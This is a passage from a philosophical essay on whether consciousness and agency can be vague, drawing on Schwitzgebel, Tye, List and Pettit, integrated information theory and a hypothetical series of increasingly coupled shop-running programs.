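We supposed that it was unsettled whether Al was a borderline case, but the argument has settled it. (This relies on the principle that whatever we have established is definitely so.) Given the two assumptions, it is therefore never borderline whether something is a borderline case. But "tall" has higher-order vagueness, since there is no exact height at which its borderline cases begin, so one of the assumptions must be false. The second is hard to give up, because without it someone might know that S50 is a group agent even though S50 is a borderline case of one, so we should reject the first.

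Hall's derivation defeats any argument that relies on the first assumption, but it shows only that *some* borderline cases are impossible to recognise. We can recognise plenty of borderline cases of "tall". An opponent could therefore make the weaker assumption that every vague word has at least one borderline case that a competent speaker could recognise, and add that consciousness has none. The derivation doesn't affect this version, because a man of 5 feet 10 inches is definitely a borderline case of "tall". The weaker assumption isn't obvious, though, and Wright's view that there are no definite borderline cases would count against it.

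Simon can also answer that his thesis is about the rules for using words, not about what anyone knows. When it is unclear whether Al is a borderline case, it may be equally unclear whether the rule about hesitating applies to him. This answer protects the thesis from the derivation, but it makes the thesis less useful against borderline consciousness. If the rules for a word can apply without anyone being able to tell, "conscious" might have rules of this kind too. Simon accepts that these rules may have features we don't yet understand.

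### Trying to imagine a borderline state

Schwitzgebel agrees that borderline consciousness seems inconceivable, but he thinks this is because people demand to know how a borderline state would feel to, say, a snail. If they imagine a definite feeling, they are imagining a conscious snail, and if they imagine no feeling, they are imagining one that isn't conscious. By definition, a borderline state isn't determinately like anything, so nobody can imagine what it is determinately like. Schwitzgebel compares this demand to refusing to believe in a borderline shade of green until someone matches it to a sample that is definitely green.

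Papineau gives a related explanation in his review of Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between imagining a conscious state from the inside and from the outside. To imagine a state from the inside, we put ourselves in a state that resembles it. If the state we are imagining is only borderline conscious, our imagining of it would presumably be borderline conscious too, so it would not give us a clear example to reflect on. Imagining it from the outside is easier. We can think of a creature whose internal states only just guide its actions, and if consciousness depends on guiding action, we have thought of a borderline case without realizing it.

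These replies explain why we would fail to imagine borderline consciousness even if it were common, so the failure is very weak evidence that borderline consciousness doesn't exist. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that the failure isn't evidence that it does exist either, and he argues for it on other grounds.

Antony and Simon might drop the appeal to imagination and argue instead that anyone who fully understood "conscious" would have some idea of what makes a case borderline. Schwitzgebel is willing to accept this and conclude that we don't fully understand the word. In the year 1500, he suggests, people may have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold, and that nothing could be halfway between living and not living. The reverse turned out to be closer to the truth, but people had still been talking about real gold and real living things. If a scientific theory one day specified how widely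 a brain must share information to be clearly conscious, and how little sharing would make it clearly not conscious, we could study brains in between and might get used to calling them borderline.

These replies don't address another difference between consciousness and baldness. One clearly bald man can be closer to the borderline than another because he has slightly more hair, but no conscious person seems closer to being unconscious than another. Schwitzgebel answers that some vague words work this way. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of "vehicle", although a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case. He also suggests that less vivid experiences might be closer to the borderline, but he prefers not to rely on this.

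### Where experience could start

Schwitzgebel sets aside the views that nothing is conscious and that everything is, which leaves either a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious or borderline cases. Most scientific theories ground consciousness in things that vary gradually, such as how widely the brain shares information, so he considers two ways a sharp line could be compatible with this gradual variation.

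Consciousness might start as abruptly as water freezes or an overloaded beam snaps, but even these changes take a little time and pass through intermediate states. If borderline consciousness is impossible even for an instant, consciousness must start more sharply than either. Freezing also changes many properties together. Ice can hold up a coin, for example, and be cut into blocks. Schwitzgebel thinks that if consciousness started in the same way, we should see memory, attention and behaviour change together when it appeared.

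The evidence doesn't fit this picture well. Much changes quickly when people wake up, but they were often conscious already, since they dream in both REM and non-REM sleep. Under anaesthesia, different brain networks can change at different times. Animals don't divide into those with all the signs of consciousness and those with none, and nobody has found a moment in foetal development when everything changes. Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that some transitions in the brain are sudden, but a defender of the sharp line needs every transition into consciousness to be sharp.

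Someone who thinks consciousness cannot be vague could reply that it starts suddenly while everything else changes gradually. Schwitzgebel thinks this would make consciousness nearly irrelevant to what people do and think. It would also separate consciousness from the brain processes that are supposed to explain it, and from the reports and test results scientists use to detect it. A dualist may not mind the separation from brain processes, because she never thought they fully explained consciousness, but it is a serious problem for a physicalist.

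The other way for consciousness to start sharply is to begin as a tiny speck. Someone's visual field might shrink to a single grey dot, which then disappears. Because the dot hardly affects what she does, it could disappear suddenly without any big change in her brain. Schwitzgebel compares this to having a single penny, which is definitely different from having no money but hardly changes what one can buy.

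He asks which animal would have only this speck. A lizard's eyes and brain give it detailed information about its surroundings, so if it sees consciously at all, we would expect it to see more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, which have fairly rich senses. To find a creature with only the simplest possible experience, we have to look at even simpler ones. David Chalmers followed this line of thought as far as thermostats, which register only whether it is too cold, and at that point nearly everything would be conscious.

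This argument assumes that an animal's experience is roughly as rich as its senses. That is questionable, because people use a great deal of information without experiencing it, as when they keep their balance while walking. A snail might likewise steer by detailed information and experience only a faint urge to withdraw. This makes the speck less strange but doesn't explain why it appears where it does. Some tiny change in a complicated nervous system would have to produce it when the previous tiny change did not, and theories based on gradual processes give no reason to expect this.

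Schwitzgebel doesn't commit to any particular example of borderline consciousness. Possible examples include some animals, foetuses, and people coming round from an anaesthetic. Another is people in experiments where a picture appears on a screen and a second image quickly covers it. They usually see the picture consciously if it lasts 200 milliseconds but not if it lasts 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether there was a picture. Each of them may still have either seen it or not. But if consciousness depends on being able to report something, some of them may be borderline cases, because they may have been able to report the picture only partly, or only when prompted in the right way.

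### The price of a sharp boundary

If consciousness is sharp, many scientific theories of it can't be exactly right. Antony argues that common versions of the identity theory, on which conscious states are brain states, would be false. For example, a physicalist who says that consciousness is widespread sharing of information in the brain has identified it with something vague, because "widespread" is vague. She could specify an exact amount of sharing instead, but Simon points out that something would then have to make our word "conscious" refer to that amount and not to a slightly larger one. The epistemicist had the same problem with the cutoff at S53.

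According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, though not in detail. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), he still thinks that physicalism implies borderline consciousness, but he now also thinks that we can't conceive of any, and that the best explanation for this is that there isn't any. He now says that the listener in his own example of the quietening sounds is consciously hearing throughout, and that at the end she is hearing silence.

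Tye's solution is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present everywhere in nature. He distinguishes ordinary consciousness from consciousness*, a quality without content that even the smallest particles have. It is never vague whether something has consciousness*. A larger thing has it only if its parts form mental representations that are available to guide thought and action. So humans have it and rocks don't, although the particles in a rock do.

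Papineau doubts that this avoids the original problem. As Tye admits, it can be vague whether a creature's parts form representations of the right kind. Suppose an insect is a borderline case. If the quality passes from the particles to the insect at some exact point, nothing about the arrangement of its parts explains why it does so there, and Tye objects to such arbitrary lines in other theories. If it is vague whether the quality passes to the insect, then it is vague whether the insect is conscious, and Tye has the borderline cases he wanted to avoid. The objection looks decisive against this theory, because Tye still faces the same choice after adding a new quality to every particle.

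Philip Goff reaches panpsychism from a different starting point in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* (2014). He argues that dualists who think vagueness is always a matter of words must deny that it can ever be vague whether something is conscious. As Schwitzgebel explains it, these dualists believe that attending to an experience reveals its nature, so if "conscious" were vague, they should be able to work out, just by thinking, all the ways of making it precise. Schwitzgebel doubts that knowing what something is tells us this much. We may know that gold is the element with 79 protons and still not know whether to call an atom gold when its protons are being held partly apart.

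Physicalists can avoid all this by holding that borderline cases could exist even if we can't conceive of them. Papineau thinks Tye should have taken this option, and compares our belief in a sharp boundary to the nineteenth-century belief that living things contain a vital force. People who believed in the force thought that a thing must either have it or lack it. Once biologists gave it up, they could accept viruses as borderline cases of life. Tye objects that there turned out to be no vital force, whereas it would be absurd to discover that there is no experience. Papineau replies that experience could be real even if we were wrong to think of it as non-physical, and that this mistake may explain why its boundary seems sharp.

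Antony also discusses the history of the word "life", and accepts that people may one day use "conscious" in a way that allows borderline cases. He thinks they would then have a new concept, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks they would have learned something about consciousness as it always was. Simon considers both possibilities but argues only against the second, that our present word is already vague without our knowing it. His argument requires that vagueness can't be hidden from someone who fully understands a word, which Hall, Schwitzgebel and Papineau give reasons to doubt. The other disputed premise is that consciousness depends only on gradual physical processes. Dualists reject it, and without it Schwitzgebel's case for borderline consciousness is much weaker.

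## Whether those arguments apply to agency

Antony and Simon argue only about consciousness, but we can replace "conscious" with "agent" to see whether their arguments would also show that agency is precise. Whether the resulting arguments work depends mainly on whether agency is a matter of how a system functions.

List and Pettit's account and the standard theory in the philosophy of action both treat agency as a matter of functional organization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory holds that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organization, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

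### Putting "agent" for "conscious"

Antony's first argument is that anyone who understands a vague word knows roughly where its borderline cases are. The ordinary word "agent" doesn't fit this description well. Davidson requires agents to have language, which excludes dogs, while Barandiaran and colleagues include bacteria. List allows that even a thermostat might be an agent in a very basic sense, although a mechanical explanation of it is simpler. Someone who understands the word can take all these views seriously, so by Antony's reasoning "agent" might not be vague either.

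But the range narrows once we settle what agency requires. Given List and Pettit's conditions, anyone who reads the records can see that S10 is not a group agent and S90 is. The range was wide because people disagreed about the conditions, so it isn't evidence of a sharp boundary. This also supports Chin's similar reply to Antony about consciousness.

Antony's second argument is that for any vague word, we should be able to imagine a row of cases that vary in something that doesn't presuppose the word. The coupling series is such a row. Its cases vary in how many kinds of decision the programs share, and sharing a decision doesn't presuppose that there is a group agent. This variation also explains why the systems in the middle are doubtful cases, so "group agent" passes even the stronger version of the test.

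Simon's argument begins with the premise that every borderline case has a positive characterization, a description that shows a competent speaker why the case is borderline. The records of S50 provide such a description. Its programs follow a common plan for half their kinds of decision, and the plan sometimes fails because a program acting alone interferes with it. A speaker who knows this can see that it would be wrong to insist either that S50 is a group agent or that it isn't.

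So the first premise is true of "group agent", but the rest of the argument needs a gap between functional descriptions and the word. For consciousness, the conceivability of zombies provides that gap. The equivalent for group agency would be a system that works exactly as S100 does but isn't a group agent. On a functional account, we can't coherently conceive of such a system, any more than we can conceive of a man with no hair who isn't bald.

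Simon asks why his argument doesn't prove too much. He answers that we have independent reason to think that few rules of usage connect physical descriptions with "conscious", but no such reason for most other words. He adds that a lack of such rules might not be enough for the argument to work. Even if colours were basic properties that no physical description captured, we could still explain a borderline case of "orange" by pointing to a shade between orange and red.

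We can easily conceive of something that only resembles an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's example of a climber who intends to loosen his hold on a rope and let another man fall. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips, so he doesn't let go on purpose. Similarly, the programs in S100 might plan to switch off the freezers, but the plan might be so long that it crashes the freezers' controllers. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denies that language models are agents and thinks that behaving like an agent doesn't show that they have the underlying capacities.

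These examples show that a full functional description has to cover a system's plans and results, how the plans bring about the results, and what the system would do if circumstances changed. A duplicate that matched S100 in all these respects would lack nothing relevant to agency that S100 has.

On functional accounts, then, the arguments for precision give no reason to think that agency is precise. But these accounts don't rule out a hidden cutoff. Simon's notion of a borderline case is neutral between theories of vagueness, so an epistemicist can accept that the records explain why S50 is borderline and still believe that S53 is the first group agent.

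### Agents that have to be conscious

Some philosophers think that agency takes more than the right organisation. Velasquez reserves real intentions for conscious minds, and Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists several others who require phenomenal consciousness. Most of them are writing about moral agency, which is roughly the ability to act for moral reasons and to be responsible for what one does:

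- Friedman and Kahn think that having intentional states requires experiencing them.
- Himma thinks that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.
- Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", which can't respond to reasons or be autonomous because they can't feel.
- Rodogno thinks that nobody can understand moral wrongness without having moral emotions.

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, also recognises plausible views on which autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness.

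Not all of these reasons bear on agency in general. Semler points out that toddlers can act even though they have no moral concepts, so Rodogno's requirement doesn't stop them from being agents. Friedman and Kahn's requirement matters more because, if they are right, an unconscious system has no beliefs or goals, however well organised it is.

Semler replies that the states that explain action don't have to involve experience. Kaitlyn packs her passport for a trip to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to have this belief. A belief doesn't have to involve experience on any of the most popular theories, whether they define beliefs by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she needn't feel anything in wanting it. If getting what we want *causes* pleasure,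 the pleasure is separate from the desire, although some philosophers analyse desire in terms of pleasure. Intentions don't need to feel like anything either. Ambre can intend to raise her arm, and raise it, without noticing that she intends to.

The examples are weaker than the point about theories. Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious people. A critic could say that their unfelt beliefs and desires count as mental states only because they belong to someone who has experiences, just as a sleeping guard is still a guard only because they can wake up. To answer this critic, Semler has to rely on the functional theories of belief and desire, which the critic presumably rejects.

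List's more practical objection is that if we build consciousness into the definition of agency, every agent is conscious by definition, and we learn nothing from saying so. The narrower definition would also be less useful in science, since economists successfully explain what firms do by their aims and information without asking whether a firm feels anything. Ordinary usage seems to support List. In a study by Knobe and Prinz, people were much more willing to ascribe intentions to groups than conscious feelings, although a later study by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggests that the reluctance about feelings is partly cultural. These are good reasons to prefer the functional definition, but they don't refute someone who thinks that unconscious "beliefs" aren't really beliefs.

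An account that requires consciousness makes agency more precise only if it requires experience, not just awareness. List distinguishes experience from awareness, which is having information that one can use and report. Groups can be aware in this sense, as when the FBI knows a fact about a case. But awareness is functional and comes in small steps. S50 is aware, as a group, of whatever is in its common record, and it is no clearer how much of this awareness is enough for agency than how much common planning is.

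### Four places where consciousness might begin

Suppose that a group agent needs both the right organisation and phenomenal consciousness, and that consciousness is precise, as Antony and Simon believe. Whether the collective has the right organisation is still vague from S41 to S64, but it clearly does from S65. Suppose also that once the collective becomes conscious, it stays conscious for the rest of the series. How the precision of consciousness affects agency then depends on where consciousness begins. The four starting points in the table are hypothetical.

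| Consciousness begins at | Not group agents | Borderline | Group agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S20 | S0 to S40 | S41 to S64 | S65 to S100 |
| S50 | S0 to S49 | S50 to S64 | S65 to S100 |
| S80 | S0 to S79 | none | S80 to S100 |
| never | all | none | none |

If consciousness begins at S20, the same systems are still borderline cases of agency. Systems S20 to S40 are conscious but too loosely organised to be agents, and from S41 onwards agency is as vague as it was before.

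If consciousness begins at S50, agency has one sharp boundary and one blurred one. S49 is definitely not a group agent, because it isn't conscious, and S50 is a borderline case. For a supervaluationist, S50 is now the first group agent on ten of the 25 thresholds, those from S41 to S50, because no earlier system is conscious. The other 15 thresholds put the first group agent later, so there is still no system that is definitely the first.

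Agency has a completely sharp boundary if consciousness begins at S65 or later, for example at S80. The organisation condition is still vague, but it clearly holds by then, so whether the collective is an agent depends only on whether it is conscious. If the collective is never conscious, the series contains no group agent, only a hundred programs, each of which is an agent only if it is itself conscious.

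A precise requirement therefore doesn't automatically make agency precise. (If consciousness is vague after all, as Schwitzgebel thinks, requiring it could even add borderline cases. Should it be unsettled from S70 to S90 whether the collective is conscious, agency would be unsettled there too, even though the organisation is clearly good enough.)

### A rule that could produce a jump

Someone who thinks that consciousness begins at S80 needs a theory that allows one more shared kind of decision to produce it. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed, is a candidate. It ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the parts of a physical system depend on one another.

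List explains a simplified version, in which we divide the system into two parts, A and B. We hold A's present state fixed, set B's at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state is. Then we do the same with the parts reversed and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division across which the parts depend on each other least, after an adjustment for their size. For example, if two switches each always move to the position the other has just been in, fixing the first and setting the second at random leaves the first switch's next position completely uncertain, which counts as 1 bit. The same is true in reverse, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch instead reverses its own position, neither depends on the other and Φ is 0.

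Many overlapping systems have some Φ, including a brain, half of that brain, and the brain together with a telephone, so the theory needs a way to decide which of them is conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory starts from the claim that every experience has borders. It derives the exclusion rule from this claim. Under this rule, as stated in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, a system is conscious if and only if it has higher Φ than any of its parts and any larger system that contains it. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds it unclear how the rule relates to the claim about experience. That complaint seems fair, since an experience could have definite borders even if something else nearby also had an experience.

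Under the rule, a gradual change in Φ can have a sudden effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each program has a Φ of 7.95 throughout the coupling series, that the whole collection has a Φ of i/10 in system Si, and that no other collection of the programs ever has a Φ higher than both of these. In S79 the whole has a Φ of 7.9, so the programs are conscious and the collection isn't. In S80 the whole has a Φ of 8.0, so the collection is conscious and the programs aren't, even though its Φ rose by only 0.1, as it does at every step. If agency requires consciousness, the collection becomes an agent at exactly this point.

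The theory might actually imply something quite different about the series, because Φ depends on physical connections and not on what the programs are deciding. If all hundred programs ran on one computer, its circuits might be just as integrated when the programs worked alone as when they shared every decision. Φ could then stay constant from S0 to S100, or rise and fall for reasons unrelated to agency.

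For human groups, the rule probably leads to the last row of the table. List argues that a firm's Φ is low because its departments are fairly self-contained, because a board would still function in some way if part of it behaved at random, and because most of the information processing happens inside people's heads. A human brain is far more integrated, so by the exclusion rule the members are conscious and the firm is not. List can accept this, but anyone who thinks that agents have to be conscious would have to conclude that no firm, court or state is an agent. *What it might be like to be a group agent* suggests that if agency turns out to require consciousness, this is a reason to defend the idea of conscious groups.

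### The objection to exclusion

The main objection to the exclusion rule is that it makes a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds it. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, points out that whether something has the *most* of anything depends on what it is compared with. Under the rule, then, one of two physically identical systems could be conscious and the other not. For example, a program in S80 would have no experience, because it belongs to a collection with a higher Φ, but an exact duplicate running alone in a corner shop would be conscious. Most people would think that whether something is in pain depends on what happens inside it, not on how tightly its neighbours are connected.

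Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, objects that the rule conflicts with a principle many materialists accept. The principle is that beings broadly similar in their behaviour, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious. S79 and S80 are about as similar as two collections can be. But this principle can't settle whether agency is sharp, because anyone who believes in a sharp boundary of consciousness already accepts that small differences sometimes matter. Blackmon's objection avoids this weakness because it concerns systems that don't differ internally at all.

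A defender of the rule can accept the result and say that consciousness is comparative, like being the highest point of a hill. This position is consistent, but it gives up a natural belief about experience to keep the borders of experiences from overlapping. Blackmon recommends dropping the rule and allowing conscious systems to overlap.

Without exclusion, the jump at S80 would disappear, because any system with a positive Φ would have at least a little consciousness. If the programs run on separate computers, the whole collection has a Φ of 0 in S0, where nothing connects them, and a small positive Φ in S1. Consciousness would therefore begin at S1, well before the collection is even a borderline group agent, and agency would be vague from S41 to S64, just as it is on a functional account.

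### What sharp agency would take

A functional description might leave out more than consciousness. On agent-causal theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an agent has a basic power to cause events that we can't explain by its beliefs and desires causing them. On volitionist theories, actions come from uncaused acts of will. We can conceive of a functional duplicate of a person that lacks this power or these acts of will, so Simon's argument could apply to agency on either theory. But most philosophers of action reject both theories. C. D. Broad objected that if a lasting thing such as a person causes an event, it is mysterious why the event happens when it does. A similar problem arises in the series of a hundred programs, because the power or acts of will would have to first appear at some particular step, and neither theory gives any reason to expect them at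 one step instead of another.

An extra ingredient can make agency sharp only if it is precise and is missing wherever the organisation is borderline. If something definitely has the ingredient but is a borderline case of the right organisation, it is a borderline agent. In the coupling series, this would not happen if consciousness started late, but "agent" also applies outside the series. A newborn baby who kicks off her blanket is very probably conscious, and it is unclear whether she is trying to get rid of it. Someone who thinks that all agency is sharp has to explain why there are no such cases, even among animals and infants.

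Integrated information theory offers no such explanation, because a system can have a high Φ without being organised like an agent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose argument List reports, describes a possible system that has a very high Φ but does nothing except a long, mechanical calculation. Aaronson takes this as evidence that Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness. But if the theory is right and his system is conscious, then consciousness doesn't require aims, and a system with half-formed aims could presumably be conscious too.

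One could avoid borderline agents by dropping the requirement of organisation and counting every conscious being as an agent. Agency would then be exactly as precise as consciousness. But a creature that felt warm all its life and never wanted or did anything would also count as an agent.

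## Counting agents when a collective is a borderline case

In S50, it may be unclear both whether the collective is an agent and whether each program still is one. As the programs make more kinds of decision together, each makes fewer on its own, so the programs may lose their agency as the collective gains it.

### Four acceptable counts

Suppose a program counts as an agent if it settles at least r of every 100 decisions alone, where r can be any number from 41 to 65. Let the threshold for the collective vary independently over the same range. In S50 each program settles 50 decisions alone, so it is an agent on ten values of r (41 to 50) and not on the other fifteen. The collective is also an agent on ten thresholds and not on fifteen. That gives 625 combinations:

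| Each program | The collective | Combinations | Number of agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| an agent | not an agent | 150 | 100 |
| an agent | an agent | 100 | 101 |
| not an agent | an agent | 150 | 1 |
| not an agent | not an agent | 225 | 0 |

No single count is true on every precisification, but it is true that the number of agents is 0, 1, 100 or 101, and false that it is 50. An epistemicist who thought all 625 combinations equally likely would calculate an expected number of 40.4 agents, though she would know that this is not the actual number.

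The number is unsettled only in the middle of the series:

| Systems | Acceptable counts |
| --- | --- |
| S0 to S35 | 100 |
| S36 to S40 | 100 or 0 |
| S41 to S59 | 100, 101, 1 or 0 |
| S60 to S64 | 1 or 0 |
| S65 to S100 | 1 |

The count of 0 is strange because, on some precisifications, the series passes from a hundred agents to one through a stage with none, although the shops order milk and cut the price of bread throughout. One might exclude this count with the rule that wherever there are decisions, some agent makes them, which leaves 100, 101 and 1 for S50.

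But the rule would also make the collective definitely an agent in S60 to S64, which were supposed to be borderline cases. The programs in those systems settle at most 40 decisions alone, so they are definitely not agents, and the rule would make the collective an agent only for that reason. A collective's status should depend on its own organisation. A builder who takes down a hundred cottages and uses the bricks for a block of flats may have no habitable building halfway through. Someone who accepts the count of 0 can say that S50 likewise contains no agents, and that nothing in it strictly decides anything, just as a sunflower doesn't decide which way to face.

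The demanding thresholds for members are a better reason to doubt the count of 0. List and Pettit's conditions don't require an agent to make any particular share of its decisions alone. Pettit's table robot is an agent with only one goal, and a program that still manages fifty kinds of decision has many. Perhaps a program that hands over half its decisions has less to do but is no less clearly an agent.

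### Smaller agents beside the group

On List and Pettit's view, people remain agents in everything they do, including their work for a group. A firm and its hundred employees are therefore 101 agents. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, agrees that groups can be agents but disagrees about what happens to their members.

Rovane holds that an agent is just a body of thoughts, intentions and actions that belong together because of a commitment to making them cohere. An agent has to work out what would be best, all things considered, and the commitment determines which things it has to consider. These may span one person's whole life, only part of it, or parts of many people's lives.

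Rovane's example is a philosophy department that is designing its doctoral programme. If the members just argue and vote, a student who asks why a course is compulsory can learn only that the members voted for it. But the members might instead pool all their thoughts about the programme and work out what these jointly support, and the department would then have reasons of its own. Those thoughts occur in the members' heads but belong to the department's point of view. Each member's other thoughts, such as those about her marriage or her own research, can belong to an agent that Rovane calls "smaller than human size".

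So the group's point of view usually replaces only part of each member's, and Rovane too would normally count 101 agents in a group of a hundred, the members plus the group itself. She makes an exception for Rousseau's general will. If a political community existed only to serve its citizens' own ends, each citizen could pursue the community's aim as her own and remain a whole agent.

The two views differ over who makes the decision when a member does the group's work. List and Pettit can attribute the decision to the member as well as the group. Rovane finds this hard to make sense of because she thinks nobody can deliberate from someone else's commitments. For example, a parent may have reason to help a child master ballet without having any reason to master ballet herself.

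Rovane's account seems to leave something out. If a department meeting clashes with the child's ballet show, someone has to choose between them, and neither the department nor the smaller agent takes both sets of reasons into account. Rovane discusses Christine Korsgaard's related argument that a human being has only one body and so must be a single agent at any one time. She replies that having one body requires only coordinated perception and movement, which people soon regain even after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains. This reply covers walking and grasping, but choosing between the meeting and the show requires weighing reasons against each other. Most people can do that, which supports List and Pettit's assumption that members are usually whole agents.

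Rovane's account suits the programs better than it suits people. Nothing in S50 weighs the common plan against a program's own plan. When the two conflict, the common plan simply fails in that program's shop. It is natural to say that half of each program's decisions belong to a smaller agent, while the other half may or may not belong to a collective one. The count is then 100 or 101, and in S100, where the programs keep nothing for themselves, it is 1. (Rovane might not accept any of the programs as agents, because she requires an agent to be ready to criticise itself when it falls short of its commitments.)

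### Two hundred robots and a computer

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a system much like S50, adapting it from a novel by Ann Leckie. A computer orbits a planet, and ten platoons of twenty robots work on the surface. If the robots only relay camera and microphone data and the computer does all the thinking, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and the computer only passes on messages, there are 200 minds. If the computer also thinks but exchanges only simple messages with the robots, there are 201.

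Schwitzgebel and Nelson focus on a system between these extremes. One of its robots may plan to pick one flower while the computer plans for it to pick another, and the robot follows the plan with the stronger signal. They suggest that the number of minds is then indeterminate. It might be 1 or 201, but it might also be 202, if the whole system has a mind in addition to its parts, or ten, if each platoon has one. We would need the answer to know how many people would die if the system were destroyed. And if a robot jumps into a volcano on the computer's instructions, it is unclear whether one person has died at another's command or one person has sacrificed a limb.

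Their main argument uses a sorites series in which the links between the robots and the computer gradually tighten. They argue that it would be surprising, at least to anyone who isn't an epistemicist, if one more bit of connection turned 201 minds into one. They are interested in persons as thinkers, not in bodies, which would number 201 throughout. Physical distance hardly matters to thought when signals cross it almost instantly.

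A harder objection is that experience comes in whole units even if the links do not. Either there is something it is like to be each robot, or there is only something it is like to be the whole system. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer with another case, in which 200 robots share a box of circuits that produces 999,999 experiences, and each robot's own circuits add one more, such as a faint circle at the edge of its vision. A switch turns off these extra experiences. If flipping the switch turns 200 minds into one, a barely noticeable change in experience removes 199 minds. If it doesn't, 200 minds have the same experiences from the same circuits, and nothing in those experiences makes them different minds.

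An opponent could accept that the switch removes 199 minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, themselves point out that such a change need not be mysterious. If someone writes down the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} and then erases the 1 and the 4, only one set remains, {2, 3}. Schwitzgebel and Nelson still think it would be wrong to count 200 subjects before the switch is flipped, because the system works almost exactly like a single subject. That seems right for most practical purposes, but it is a weaker objection than the original one.

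In the later paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea when someone has both at once. They distinguish two ways the number of subjects might not be a definite whole number. It could be indeterminate, so that nothing settles whether there is one subject or two, or it could be a definite fraction, such as 7/8. They argue only that at least one of these is possible. For a system that falls somewhere between having 1 subject and having 201, they advise against saying "101", because that suggests a crowd of 101 ordinary people.

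Many people find partly unified experiences inconceivable, since it seems that two experiences must either occur together or not. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, much as Schwitzgebel did about borderline states, that a single unified act of imagination can't combine two experiences that aren't fully unified. Nobody expects to imagine having one person's taste of tea together with another person's experience of a sonata. A creature whose tentacles did some of its thinking might be able to imagine partly unified experiences in a partly unified way.

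This answers the objection from imagination, but another argument noted in the paper doesn't depend on what we can imagine. If nothing is vague at the most basic level of reality, and the unity of experience is part of that level, then unity can't be vague. Integrated information theory also always gives a whole number of subjects. In *Counting subjects* (2024), a paper on split-brain patients and octopuses, Gottlieb and Fischer simply assume that there is always an objective answer to how many subjects an animal contains.

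The argument from gradual connection is stronger for agents than for conscious subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson have to assume that experience depends on processes that can vary gradually, whereas on List and Pettit's account agency consists of such processes. The argument for agents also doesn't require us to imagine how it feels to be partly merged with another agent, and a common plan is hardly fundamental to reality. Overlap is less puzzling for agents too, since two committees can easily share a treasurer, while it is controversial whether two subjects could share a single experience.

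Even if it is 0.4 true that the collective in S50 is an agent, nothing about S50 suggests that the collective is four-tenths of an agent or that S50 contains 40.4 agents.

### Which collection is the agent?

In the coupling series, the only candidate for the group agent was the collection of all hundred programs. The joining series has many more candidates. In J50, the fifty programs that have joined are fully coupled, and so are any forty-nine of them. These fifty programs form more than a quadrillion collections of two or more.

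It may also be vague which programs belong to the group. Suppose programs join gradually, so that fifty have joined completely, forty-five work alone, and the other five share 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54 of their hundred kinds of decision, respectively. The group might consist of the fifty plus any combination of the five, including none, which gives 32 candidates. If every program that shares more than a member does is also a member, six candidates remain, with fifty to fifty-five members.

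Philosophers call this the problem of the many. Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, traces it to Peter Unger, who raised it in 1980 about clouds and other ordinary objects. A tree has no exact edge, so millions of slightly different collections of particles are equally good candidates for making it up. If each collection makes up an object, and any object that differs from a tree by a few particles is also a tree, then there are millions of trees where we thought there was one. There are several replies:

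- There are no trees.
- There are millions of trees, but in everyday counting we treat things that overlap almost completely as one. David Lewis suggested this way of counting.
- All the candidates exist, and on each precisification of "tree" exactly one of them is a tree. This is the supervaluationist reply.
- The tree is itself a vague object, with no precise set of parts.
- Most of the collections don't make up anything at all.

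Segal thinks the problem is much harder for conscious beings. If millions of subjects exist wherever there seems to be one person, a surgeon choosing which of two patients gets a kidney should prefer the one with the larger surface area, because this would save more subjects. He argues that the supervaluationist reply doesn't help here because "conscious" doesn't seem vague, whether something is conscious seems to depend only on what it is like inside, and "I" seems to refer to one definite thing.

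These considerations have much less force against group agents. "Group agent" is vague, and a group's status can reasonably depend on what surrounds it. Forty-nine of the programs may fail to be an agent in their own right just because the fiftieth works with them as closely as they work with one another. The supervaluationist reply therefore seems to succeed for groups, but it needs a rule that two collections are not both agents if they overlap almost completely. The rule can't forbid all overlap, because a faculty may be an agent within a university, and on the count of 101, each program is an agent within the collective.

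Lewis's way of counting also works better for groups. If people ran the shops and the group owed an injured customer £10,000, she couldn't collect £60,000 by suing all six candidates. It would still be unsettled whether the managers of the five half-joined shops had to contribute.

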